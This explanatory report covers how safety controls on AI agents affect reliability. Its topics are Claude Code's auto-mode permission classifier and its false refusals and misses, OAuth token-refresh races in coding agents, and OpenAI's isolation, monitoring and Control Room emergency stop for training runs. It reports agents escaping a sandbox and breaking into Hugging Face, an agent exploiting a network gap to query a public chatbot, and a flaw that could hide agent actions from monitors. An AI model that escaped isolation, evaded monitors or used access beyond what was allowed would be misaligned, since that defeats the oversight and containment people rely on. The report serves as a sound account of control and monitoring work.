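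The old limit also gave some protection against the classifier's misses. If an agent keeps attempting something harmful and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Repeated attempts at the same thing are not fully independent, so these figures only illustrate why it helps to stop an agent that keeps trying.

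#### Why refusals come in groups

Wrongful refusals are also unlikely to be independent of one another. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the remote copies of the project that were already configured when the session started. If the agent has to write to the team's cloud storage, the classifier may refuse, and it will probably refuse the next attempt for the same reason. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, repeated refusals for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

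This makes the limit of three much more important than the 0.4% rate suggests. If errors were independent, a run of 200 calls would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of three wrongful refusals in a row, and a 55% chance of at least one. If wrongful refusals always came in groups of three, at the same 0.4% average, only about 23% of runs would have any, but all of those runs would reach the limit. The truth is presumably somewhere in between.

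Configuration can solve this problem, but retrying doesn't. An administrator can list the company's repositories, storage and internal addresses in plain sentences, and the classifier reads the list along with its rules. Claude Code can also draft these entries from the project and recent sessions. Anthropic recommends adding the company's code-hosting accounts and main internal services first, because this removes the most common false positives. For a one-off action, the user can say what they intend and let Claude retry. Teams that plan to run agents overnight should probably do some daytime runs first to see what the classifier refuses.

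### When the classifier cannot answer

Auto mode adds another part that has to work, the classifier. If it gives no decision, Claude Code normally blocks the action, so the control fails closed. The agent can still read files and edit the project, but it generally cannot run tests or download anything unless the user's rules already allow the command.

Anthropic's error documentation lists several ways this can happen. The classifier's model may be overloaded, reach a usage limit or take too long to answer. These faults usually pass, and the agent often succeeds by retrying after a few seconds. Other faults last longer. If a customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has permission to use the main model but not the classifier's, every check fails until someone changes the account. In an earlier version, an expired login token made Claude Code refuse every action that needed a check until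 the token was renewed. Claude Code now renews the token and repeats the check once.

The classifier makes the agent less reliable only when it fails while the agent's own model is working, because an agent without its model cannot work anyway. This can happen because Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, and when Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, they go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default. A session running on an Opus model can therefore lose its classifier while the agent itself works normally. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the check as part of the agent's own model requests. This removes the separate call, but the agent still depends on the check, which can also time out on the server.

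A long run can also produce a conversation that is too long for the classifier, which reads part of it with each action. Claude Code can often shorten the conversation automatically. If that fails when Claude Code is using its own classifier requests, it asks the user in an interactive session, but an unattended run with no way to ask has to skip the action.

Two controls can also interfere with each other. Companies can install hooks, small programs that inspect or change the agent's commands before they run. If a hook changes a command after the server has checked it, Claude Code may refuse the command because the server hasn't checked the new version. The refusal is reasonable, but it may puzzle a company that installed the hook to make its agents safer.

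The error message matters because "this is unsafe" and "I could not check this" call for different responses. Before a correction in 2026, Claude Code gave the agent the same message for both when another safety filter blocked the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. It also counted these blocks towards the limits of three and twenty, as if they were real refusals. Claude Code now tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe and advises it to go on with other work, since the same conversation would trigger the filter again. These blocks no longer count towards either limit.

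When the server does the checking, ten responses in a row without a decision normally stop the agent's turn, and an unattended run ends with an error. Repeated refusals no longer end an unattended run. This difference seems sensible, because an agent can often do the rest of its task after one action is refused but can do very little without its classifier. The owner also learns from the error that something went wrong.

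### Comparing the classifier with people

An automatic check with these drawbacks could still be better than permission prompts if people review commands badly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

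The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly let through. If people like these had to approve everything the classifier allowed, misses would fall from 116 to 110, and all the interruptions would return. The result probably applies less to an engineer who is about to change a live database, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

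The experiment tested the classifier only on dangerous commands, so one that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 89% is therefore hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, and the August article doesn't give a new one. Anthropic had changed the classifier in the meantime. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past it, the engineers gave it more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It is unclear whether it also began to refuse more legitimate work.

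Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May. This figure doesn't distinguish correct refusals from mistakes, though Vorwerck treats it as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. At the false positive rate of 0.4% per call in Anthropic's test, independent mistakes alone would produce a refusal in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked calls. If Gusto's sessions were usually longer than that, its classifier must have had a lower false positive rate than in Anthropic's test, or its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer sessions.

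Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their mode. One of the Gusto engineers in Vorwerck's article turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, the manual sessions contain riskier work.

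The benefit to unattended work is easier to see. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes when it finished at 5 a.m.

### Tasks where the permission is ambiguous

An independent test produced much worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many things they covered, and how much damage a mistake could do. In a typical request, the user asks Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to other people or other tickets. Each request had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to change.

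Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on these requests in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model compared each one with the list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

| Actions | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
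| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 0 of 42 | 51 of 51 |

Part of the gap from Anthropic's 17% comes from file edits. The benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and when the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the records directly. Auto mode allows such edits without a check, so every unsafe one counted as a miss. This matters more for projects whose files control real machines than for those where a mistaken edit changes nothing until a person has reviewed it.

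But the classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check, mainly because of the choice of tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets with similar names next to each other. To tell them apart, the classifier would often have to know who owns a job, and that information is in the command results, which it never sees. It seems to have relied partly on how sweeping a command looked. It was more likely to flag a command that deleted several branches than one that deleted a single wrong branch, which usually passed.

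The false positives differ for a similar reason. Most of the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's sample were probably routine and not close to being forbidden, whereas the benchmark contains hardly any routine work. The classifier blocked 9.2% of safe actions when a request concerned low-risk systems and 34.8% when it concerned high-risk ones such as production servers. Some of these refusals were also repeats. After the classifier blocked a legitimate restart of several services, the agent tried restarting them one at a time, and each new refusal counted as another false positive.

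Neither set of figures therefore gives the classifier's error rate for every use. A developer who wants an agent to fix bugs overnight should expect a rate closer to 0.4%, and a team that lets one manage shared servers should expect a rate closer to the benchmark's. The benchmark tests only one type of danger, with one agent model, and dates from April 2026, before Anthropic's later changes. But its tasks are plausible. In one of the incidents that led Anthropic to build auto mode, an agent was asked to cancel a job and picked the one with the most similar name.

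Even with so many wrongful refusals, the agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks in auto mode, compared with 38 when it had no permission checks. The four-task difference could easily be chance, since each request ran only once in each mode. But the result supports the idea that an agent can recover from a refusal, at least on short tasks. Service restarts had the most false positives, yet the number of those tasks completed safely rose from 14 to 19 out of 32.

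### Commands that look the same

Making the classifier stricter or more lenient cannot fix cases where a safe and a dangerous command look identical. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 102 pairs of tasks. In both tasks of a pair, the user asks the agent to run the same tool with the same command. In one task the tool only does its job, and in the other it also deletes or overwrites a file it should have left alone.

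The researchers ran auto mode with its own rules but used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the results apply to the design more than to Anthropic's product. Auto mode blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the harmless tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced that share to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

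The researchers' system, Caper, gives the approver more information. Before the approver decides, Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and briefly reports which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. If the approver refuses, Caper discards the changes and explains why. With these reports, the same model blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks, and harm in the dangerous ones fell to 7.8%. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 7.8% to 40.2%.

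The trial run adds about half a second to each command that the approver allows. A more serious limit is that Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy, so it runs commands without access to the outside network. It can show that a build script deletes source code, but it cannot test restarting a production server or cancelling a colleague's job.

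## Credentials that expire while an agent is working

If an agent's login expires partway through a task, its next call fails, even if the call is harmless, and this can stop the agent. Most such logins use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing the password. The Agentic AI Foundation is the industry body behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The foundation notes that OAuth systems often assume fairly short interactions. An agent's task, however, may run for hours and involve several services.

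### Access tokens and refresh tokens

The user logs in once, usually in a browser, and an authorization server gives the program an access token to send with every request. Anyone who copies the token can use it too, so the server makes it expire soon. Arcade, a company that builds tools for agents, gives 15 minutes as a possible lifetime. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment works for another half hour on average, while a one-year token would work for another six months.

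The server may also issue a refresh token so that the user doesn't have to log in every hour. This token lasts longer than the access token, and the program sends it only to the authorization server, in exchange for a new access token. A stolen refresh token is therefore more useful to a thief than a stolen access token. The IETF, which writes internet standards, addressed this risk in its OAuth security guidance, RFC 9700, in January 2025. Some programs, such as those on a user's laptop, cannot keep a secret to prove their identity. For these, the guidance requires authorization servers either to tie each refresh token to a cryptographic key held by the program or to use rotation.

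With rotation, each refresh token works only once. Every refresh returns a new refresh token along with the new access token, and the server cancels the old refresh token but keeps a record of which login it came from. If a thief has copied the token, the thief and the owner will eventually both try to use it, and the second attempt reveals the theft. Either attempt could be the thief's, so the server revokes the current refresh token and the owner has to log in again.

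The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but an authorization server that supports it must follow OAuth 2.1. This draft update of the OAuth standard offers the same choice between keys and rotation. Agent programs must keep refresh tokens confidential and not assume they will receive any. A tool server must answer an expired token with error 401, while error 403 means that the login lacks a permission. The agent program can then tell whether to refresh its token or ask the user for more access.

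### Two accidents that look like theft

Refresh token rotation relies on a legitimate program never using the same token twice. Suppose two agent processes, A and B, share a saved login with the refresh token R0.

1. The access token expires, and both processes send R0 to the server.
2. A's request arrives first. The server cancels R0 and gives A a new access token and a new refresh token, R1.
3. B's request arrives with R0. The server takes this for theft and revokes R1.
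4. B fails immediately. A keeps working until its new access token expires, perhaps an hour later, and then finds that R1 is useless.

By then, A is failing because of something that happened much earlier in another process. A more lenient server might reject B's request without revoking R1, so that only B has to log in again.

A single process can get into the same trouble if the network drops a reply. It sends R0, the server cancels R0 and issues R1, and the connection breaks before R1 arrives. The process can't tell whether the network lost the request or the reply. Retrying is correct if the request was lost, but if the reply was lost, it presents a used token and looks like theft. Giving up doesn't help either, because R0 no longer works. Shopify has had to deal with incomplete refreshes while moving apps from non-expiring to expiring tokens. In *Migrating from non expiring to expiring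 access tokens*, a thread on its developer forum, a staff member announced an update to protect apps when this happens.

Both accidents are sporadic because they depend on timing. Suppose a refresh takes one second, and each process makes its next call at a random moment in the 30 seconds after the token expires. Even if each process checks for a newer token before refreshing, two processes have a 6.6% chance of colliding at each expiry. Over eight hours with one-hour tokens, the chance of at least one collision is about 42% with two processes and 66% with four. With five-minute tokens, two processes are almost certain to collide over the same period. Shorter access token lifetimes therefore limit theft but make collisions more likely.

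Lost replies are rarer for any one user. If the network loses one reply in 10,000, an agent that refreshes hourly will lose one about every 14 months of continuous work. A company running 1,000 such agents will see two or three cases a day.

Faults that few users see are hard to diagnose. In *Continuously being logged out and having to re-auth*, Shopify staff investigating repeated logouts from a command-line tool wrote that most users were unaffected and that they saw no clear trend. They had not established whether token refreshes caused the logouts.

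### Logouts in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor

OpenAI repaired this kind of fault in Codex several times. Users kept seeing a message that their refresh token "was already used" and that they should sign in again. *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server* (Traut, 2026) describes two causes that OpenAI addressed on February 18. The command-line version of Codex already checked the credential file for newer tokens before refreshing, but the part that serves other apps did not.

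The other cause was a user logging in to a different account while two copies of Codex were running, one busy and one idle. The new login replaced the credential file. The busy copy then refreshed its old login but could not save the new token, because the file now belonged to the other account. When the idle copy resumed, its token no longer worked. Codex now stops the refresh immediately in this case. The user still gets an error, but it explains the cause better.

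Another repair followed five weeks later. Chen explains in *Fix* that Codex also refreshed old logins in advance, using the copy of the token in memory. One process could therefore keep R0 long after another had replaced it, so the two could conflict without refreshing at the same moment. Users had noticed repeated errors when several copies were running, and the errors stopped when they closed the extra ones. Chen tested two processes with a mock login server. Before the repair, the server received the same refresh token twice. Afterwards, it received the token once, and the other process read the new one from disk. The repair made the advance refresh use the routine that already checked the file, which seems safer than maintaining the same check in several places.

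Claude Code had a similar series of faults. Most of the dates below come from *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, a list kept by MintMCP, which sells MCP software. The May 7 entry comes from claudekit (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's release notes.

| Date of fix, 2026 | Fault in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| February 25 | Several running copies raced to refresh the same login |
| April 22 | When processes competed for the lock that makes them take turns, one could refresh without it |
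| April 22 | On a Mac, a simultaneous refresh could overwrite a new token |
| May 7 | A refresh race erased the shared login and left parallel sessions with error 401 |
| May 8 | Refresh tokens disappeared when several MCP servers refreshed at once, so some users had to log in daily |
| July 9 | One failed refresh forced the user to log in again by hand |

These lists don't show how many sessions failed. One user's report, *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns*, describes the main session intermittently losing its login after starting three or four agents in parallel. The suggested workaround was to run at most three agents and start them 30 seconds apart, four times the 7.5 seconds the report gives for the lock. The user could keep working, but with less work running in parallel.

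A Cursor user with about four windows open reported that at least one needed a new login within 24 hours (*OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, 2026). Another report, *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, describes a different fault. The logs showed a successful refresh every five minutes, but Cursor kept calling tools with the expired token, so checking only whether refreshes succeeded would not have revealed the problem.

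A program can also delete a login that still works. *fix(auth): recover from concurrent session refreshes* (wyattjoh, 2026) describes how two processes of the developer tool Clerk could try to refresh the same login at the same time. The process that failed received an error, treated the saved credentials as invalid, and deleted them, even though the other process had just replaced them with valid ones. Clerk's developers merged a fix on April 28.

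### Shorter lives for npm tokens and web certificates

In September 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of libraries on npm, the registry for JavaScript code libraries. After the attacks, GitHub, which runs npm, shortened the lifetime of new publishing tokens to seven days by default and 90 days at most, starting in October. In December, it revoked the older "classic" tokens, which had no expiry date.

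An automated release job that had used one of these tokens for years would then fail at its next release. For a library with two releases a year, that could be months after the change, when the team may have forgotten the announcement. A team that keeps using stored tokens has to replace them at least four times a year. The alternative is trusted publishing, in which the build service identifies the job to npm, and npm issues a credential for that release alone. This leaves no stored token to steal or renew, but the release also depends on the build service's identity system. At first, npm accepted only jobs on machines hosted by GitHub or GitLab, so teams with their own build machines still had to replace tokens.

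Web certificates, which let a program check that it has reached the real server, expire on a longer schedule. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum life of a public certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Under the 47-day limit, a thief who steals a server's private key could impersonate the server for weeks instead of a year. But for a company with 1,000 certificates, the minimum number of renewals would rise from about 920 a year to about 7,800. If one renewal in a thousand fails unnoticed, the company would have about eight expired certificates a year instead of one.

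The failure rate probably won't stay the same, though. People forget a yearly manual renewal or leave the company before it is due, while a monthly automatic renewal is tested often. Shorter certificate lifetimes may therefore improve reliability for companies that automate renewal, but they will burden owners of old equipment whose certificates must be replaced by hand. An agent that connects to such a device after a missed renewal will get the same error every time it retries.

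### What each remedy costs

One way to prevent races is to have a single process refresh the token for all the others, or to make the processes take turns with a lock. But if the process doing the refresh hangs, the others wait, and if they stop waiting too soon, the race returns, as it did in Claude Code. A lock on one computer also can't coordinate processes on several computers. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* therefore tells companies that run Codex in automated jobs not to share a login file between simultaneous jobs or machines. Jobs that share one must run one at a time, which takes longer. On temporary machines, each job must also save the updated file before the machine disappears. If that step fails after a refresh, the next job starts with a used token, as if the network had lost the reply. OpenAI recommends ordinary API keys for most automation. These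 avoid rotation, but a stolen key works until someone revokes it.

A short grace period solves both the race and the lost reply, because the server still accepts the old refresh token and gives a late process or a retry a working login. But it also makes theft harder to detect. If a thief and the owner both use the same token before the period ends, the server treats the reuse as accidental. The IETF's other option, tying the token to a key, avoids this problem. A copied token is useless without the key, so the server doesn't need to cancel the token after each use. However, the program and the server both have to support this, and the program has to protect the key.

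Refreshing a token well before it expires leaves time to retry if the authorization server is briefly down. Claude Code has done this for MCP logins since September 2025. But the margin has to suit the token's lifetime. According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, Claude Code was refreshing five-minute tokens before every request until Anthropic changed it to use them for half their lifetime. A server may also revoke a token early, so a program can't rely entirely on its own clock. In April 2026, according to claudekit, Claude Code began refreshing its own login after a 401 error as well, because sessions were failing when their tokens expired partway through.

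A program cannot refresh a login past the final date set by the service. Buildkite's *Remote MCP Server sessions refresh automatically and add a redirect confirmation step* describes replacing a fixed seven-day limit with one-hour access tokens and refresh tokens that remain renewable for up to 30 days of continued use. This removes the weekly interruption but gives someone who steals an active login more time to use it. A warning before the final date helps if it reaches someone. Since November 4, 2026, Anthropic has included the login's final date in the machine-readable results of unattended Claude Code runs, so a script can check it before starting a long job. The text output shows a warning starting ten days before that date.

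If a login fails anyway, an agent with saved progress still has to wait for someone to log in, but it doesn't have to repeat its earlier work. It does have to check whether its last action succeeded, or it may do it twice. Saved copies can also cause login failures. Cloudflare offers snapshots that copy a sandbox's whole disk, and gives an example of starting four sandboxes from one snapshot. If the disk contains a login file, all four agents start with the same refresh token. Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back a token that has already been used.

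Keeping credentials outside the sandbox avoids this problem. Anthropic's hosted agent service does this with a proxy and a vault. Cloudflare's proxy adds the secret to each request as it leaves the sandbox, so a snapshot of the sandbox can't include it. The proxy can also be the only process that refreshes logins, which prevents races between agents.

But the proxy then becomes a single point of failure. A refresh race usually logs out one user's agents, while a broken proxy stops every authenticated call from every agent behind it. Each call also needs both the proxy and the service to be working, so their availabilities multiply. Letting agents bypass a broken proxy doesn't help, because requests without a credential fail anyway, and giving agents the real keys during an outage would remove the protection. A second proxy helps if the first one crashes, but if both refresh the same logins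 without coordinating, they can race each other and log out all the agents that use a login. The proxy should also return an error that identifies it as the cause. If it instead forwards a request without the credential, the service will return a 401, and someone may waste time logging in again when the login is still valid.

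## Network isolation and emergency stops in OpenAI's training runs

A proxy that holds an agent's credentials needs a connection to the outside world, but a developer may prefer that its agents have no such connection during training. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and it paused training twice in 2026 while it tightened their isolation.

Isolation matters more during training than in a finished product. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from OpenAI, explains that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. *LEGO-RL* reports that an agent in training may earn rewards by fetching published answers. An agent with live network access can also harm other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a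 platform for sharing AI models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts now doubt whether standard network restrictions can contain the most capable models.

### What stops working offline

Many coding tasks start by downloading libraries. Without the internet, the download fails and the project's tests may not run. The agent also can't look up documentation for an unfamiliar library or complete tasks that require live access, such as checking a program against a real web service. The user of a commercial coding agent can often approve an exception when the sandbox blocks a download, but a training run involves far too many attempts for anyone to approve exceptions by hand.

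OpenAI's substitute for live internet access is what it calls an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes it as a collection of saved and indexed web material that agents can use without touching live websites. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", so presumably a few tests still need it. If nobody saved the page with the answer, a search can mislead the agent by returning other pages, and the agent can't easily tell that the task is impossible.

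Isolated networks usually provide software libraries through a package mirror, which is a local copy of a library registry. Many projects can use the mirror after changing only the registry address. But some installers download additional files from other sites, and those downloads still fail. A library missing from the mirror may also produce the same "not found" error as a misspelled name. The agent might then write its own replacement for a library that exists, and the grading program might reject the result.

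A mirror can hold a fixed copy of the registry or fetch libraries on request. A fixed copy needs no internet connection, but it lacks everything published since its last update, including security fixes. A mirror that fetches on request stays current, but it is connected to both the agents and the internet, so a flaw in it could give an agent access to the internet. An allowlist has a similar weakness because it depends on the security of the services at the permitted addresses.

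### Protecting the permitted services

After the July incident, OpenAI removed many of the connections from its training environment but kept some to metrics, logging and authentication services. It then had teams of AI agents search the environment for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no way out that they could easily exploit without the monitors detecting them. OpenAI patched software, tightened the network rules and reported the flaws to the vendors.

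Removing the services altogether would create other problems. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. Without logs, engineers would struggle to tell a blocked download from a crashed container, and without monitoring they would lose another security control.

A developer could go further and physically disconnect its data centres. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said this would require research teams at data centres around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. Repairs would probably be slower too, as they were at Facebook in 2021, when engineers couldn't log in remotely.

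### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from producing output in research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, describes the recovery. Engineers fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

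The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to harden the research environments and extend its monitoring. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, a model in development that OpenAI thought might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the new environments.

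The next incident came on September 20. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned unrelated results. The agent eventually found a gap in the network controls and sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot. It never identified the person, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

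OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's conditions for resuming: proof that the gap was closed, and further security tests. Engineers added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

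It is unclear whether the stored web contained enough to solve the task. If it didn't, the isolation made the task impossible, and an agent that keeps trying in that situation is more likely to start testing its restrictions. Developers can reduce this risk by checking beforehand that a task is solvable offline. Davidovich and colleagues did a similar check by running known solutions under their strict policy.

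### An alert without a stop

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the September incident within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

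Under a rule from August, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This should have limited the delay even without an automatic stop. The September alert was genuine, yet the run continued for about two hours beyond that limit. The automatic stop may have made people slower to act, because a reviewer who expects one may assume that a run that hasn't been stopped is allowed to continue. An alert that also showed whether the run was still active and whether a stop had failed would have removed that doubt.

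### How Control Room stops a job

On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to model output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job registers with Control Room and gets an ID linked to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe to run.
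2. The job sends this ID with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, which runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job is still authorized.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room says no and the engine refuses the request.

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers' code is decentralized and changes often. A bug in one job's code therefore can't prevent the stop. But that code keeps running afterwards and can keep requesting output. If it treats the refusal as an ordinary fault, it may retry endlessly or send half-finished attempts to be graded. Training on those attempts could mislead the model, as the sandbox faults at Tencent could.

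Model output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop order. Raj attributes the delay to a cache of recent approvals, which lets Control Room handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero, but cached approvals may also keep jobs running when Control Room is briefly unavailable. Without them, every request might need an immediate answer from Control Room, unless OpenAI finds a way to send stop orders directly to the engines.

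Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported in November that this already applied to research on the most capable models and would soon cover the rest. This makes sense for an emergency stop, because an attacker or an escaped agent could otherwise avoid being stopped by disabling the service. But it puts Control Room in the path of every research request, like Google's Service Control, so a fault in it could halt all the company's research at once.

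#### Where the time goes

The 35 seconds starts only after a person or system decides to stop the job. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes, acknowledgement another three, and the manual stop about 150 minutes. With Control Room and an immediate decision, the whole process would have taken less than 19 minutes. If the teams had used their full 30 minutes to review the alert, it would have taken about 46 minutes. Making the last step instant would save only 35 seconds in either case.

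The July incident also left time for a review before the agents did damage. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even a manual stop as slow as September's would have come before the break-in. Future agents may do damage faster, so two incidents are weak evidence that people will always have half an hour to respond.

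An emergency stop also depends on detecting the behavior that should trigger it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

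### What a false alarm costs

An automatic stop that acts within seconds leaves no time to check whether the alarm is genuine. How much a false alarm costs depends mainly on whether the run can continue from a saved state. Suppose a run needs D days of computing, and false alarms occur at random at an average rate of r per day. If every alarm forces the run to start again from the beginning, the average number of days it takes to finish is

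(e^(rD) − 1) / r

If the run saves its state every hour, an alarm destroys half an hour of work on average. Adding 30 minutes for a review and 15 for a restart brings the cost to 75 minutes per alarm. For a run that needs 14 days, the difference is enormous:

| False alarms | Average extra time with hourly saves | Average extra time when starting again |
|---|---|---|
| One every 30 days | 35 minutes | 4 days |
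| One every 10 days | 1 hour 45 minutes | 17 days |
| One every 5 days | 3 hours 30 minutes | 63 days |

These rates are only illustrations. Developers normally save the model at regular intervals during a large run, so they should rarely have to start again from nothing. The agents' unfinished attempts are harder to save, because each has its own files and running programs. If a stop destroys a six-hour attempt near its end, that work is lost even if the model was saved recently.

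Pausing a job therefore loses less work than ending it, provided the attempts can be frozen in place. In July, OpenAI described a monitor it has used for single agents, which pauses an agent's session and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. A training run could work similarly, with an immediate automatic pause, after which a person decides whether to end the job. Control Room is meant to handle both stops and pauses. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require AI companies to be able to throttle or suspend their models as well as shut them down, according to a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

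A saved state helps less after a genuine alarm. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the reward signal had correctly penalized its behaviour. It could presumably have restored an earlier version, but it would then have had to judge whether that version was safe to keep training.

The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real problems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A reviewing model then examines the flagged activity, and an investigating agent looks more closely at anything still suspicious. Activity from reinforcement learning runs on the most capable models skips the first layer and goes straight to the reviewing model. These later checks should remove many false alarms before they reach a person, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for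 Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many false alerts led to interventions.

There is similarly little information about lost work. The August post acknowledges that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't give the total delay or the amount of work lost in the jobs OpenAI stopped. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model inference being monitored, though this varies widely between jobs.

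### Strict security or failed controls

The pauses can be seen as a drawback of strict security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the monitoring will reduce profit margins and that customers will wait longer for new agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company's requirements "slow the pace of model releases" in return for more confidence that it can proceed safely.

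But OpenAI paused training because its controls had failed. The September agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and the automatic stop didn't work. In *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, Doan quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, who called it unfortunate that this was still possible after the improvements since July. On this view, better isolation would have given OpenAI more training time.

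The second reading fits the September pause better. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and once that proved false, the company no longer had a sound argument for continuing. Pausing everything still reflected strict standards, since a less cautious company might have closed the gap and carried on. The August pause is harder to classify, because OpenAI was responding to Astra's expected capabilities as well as to the July incident. Astra would probably have needed stronger isolation even if the incident had not happened, though OpenAI might then have introduced it without halting so much work at once.

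Strict security requires OpenAI to run the monitoring, maintain the offline web and reserve computing power for continuous security tests, even when no agent escapes. These measures may also reduce the amount of work done by more than the pauses did. If total computing power is fixed, 20% monitoring overhead reduces the monitored work by about 17%, while the two pauses together lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year. The comparison is rough, because the pauses covered different kinds of work and some jobs were on hold for much longer.

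## Prompt-injection defences and the tasks they prevent

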